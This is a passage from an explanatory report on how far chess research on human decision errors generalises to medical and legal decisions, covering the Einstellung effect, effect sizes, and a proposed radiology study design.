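| Go | Met | Met | Estimated in nearly all positions |
| Four-in-a-row | Met | Hard for new players, but few people have long practice | Exact |
| Heart attack testing | Many instances, but incomplete context | Met | Possible for groups of decisions, under assumptions |
| Bail | Many instances, but incomplete context | Met | Possible for groups of decisions, if people agree on the goal |

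### How much weight to give a chess result

Chess is most useful to researchers studying other decisions as a source of precise hypotheses. Because thousands of people face the same chess position, researchers can notice patterns that would be very hard to see in a hospital, such as problems that experienced people get wrong more often than novices. A medical researcher who knows that such problems exist in chess has a reason to look for them in medicine and some idea of how.

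Chess can also show that certain protections against error are not enough. The Einstellung experiments show that experience and full information don't reliably keep people from missing a better option. This effect is one of the best candidates for a general finding because it also appears in Luchins's water-jug puzzles. Those puzzles have little in common with chess, so peculiarities of chess or chess players are unlikely to explain it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's evidence that doctors give too much weight to obvious symptoms looks similar, but the cause could be different, because a doctor may consider every diagnosis and still weigh the evidence badly.

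Effect sizes and rankings of predictors are the hardest chess findings to generalise. The size of an effect in chess depends on the players, the positions and the clock. Difficulty predicted endgame errors better than skill did partly because the positions varied so much in difficulty, and a hospital's cases could vary much less. Hospitals and courts also have ways of catching errors that chess forbids, such as asking a colleague, so a chess study can't show how many mistakes would remain after a second opinion.

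Even a finding that appears in chess, Go and four-in-a-row might depend on features these games share, such as an opponent, complete information and turns. Testing it on a professional task with known answers would be more informative. For example, to compare skill, time and difficulty directly in a medical setting, a researcher could ask radiologists of varying experience to read the same old scans, all from cases where later tests or years of follow-up had established whether the patient had cancer. The researcher could set the reading time at random and measure each scan's difficulty from the errors of a separate group of radiologists. The scans would need to include ordinary cases as well as the suspicious ones that doctors had chosen to investigate, or the problem of selected outcomes would return.
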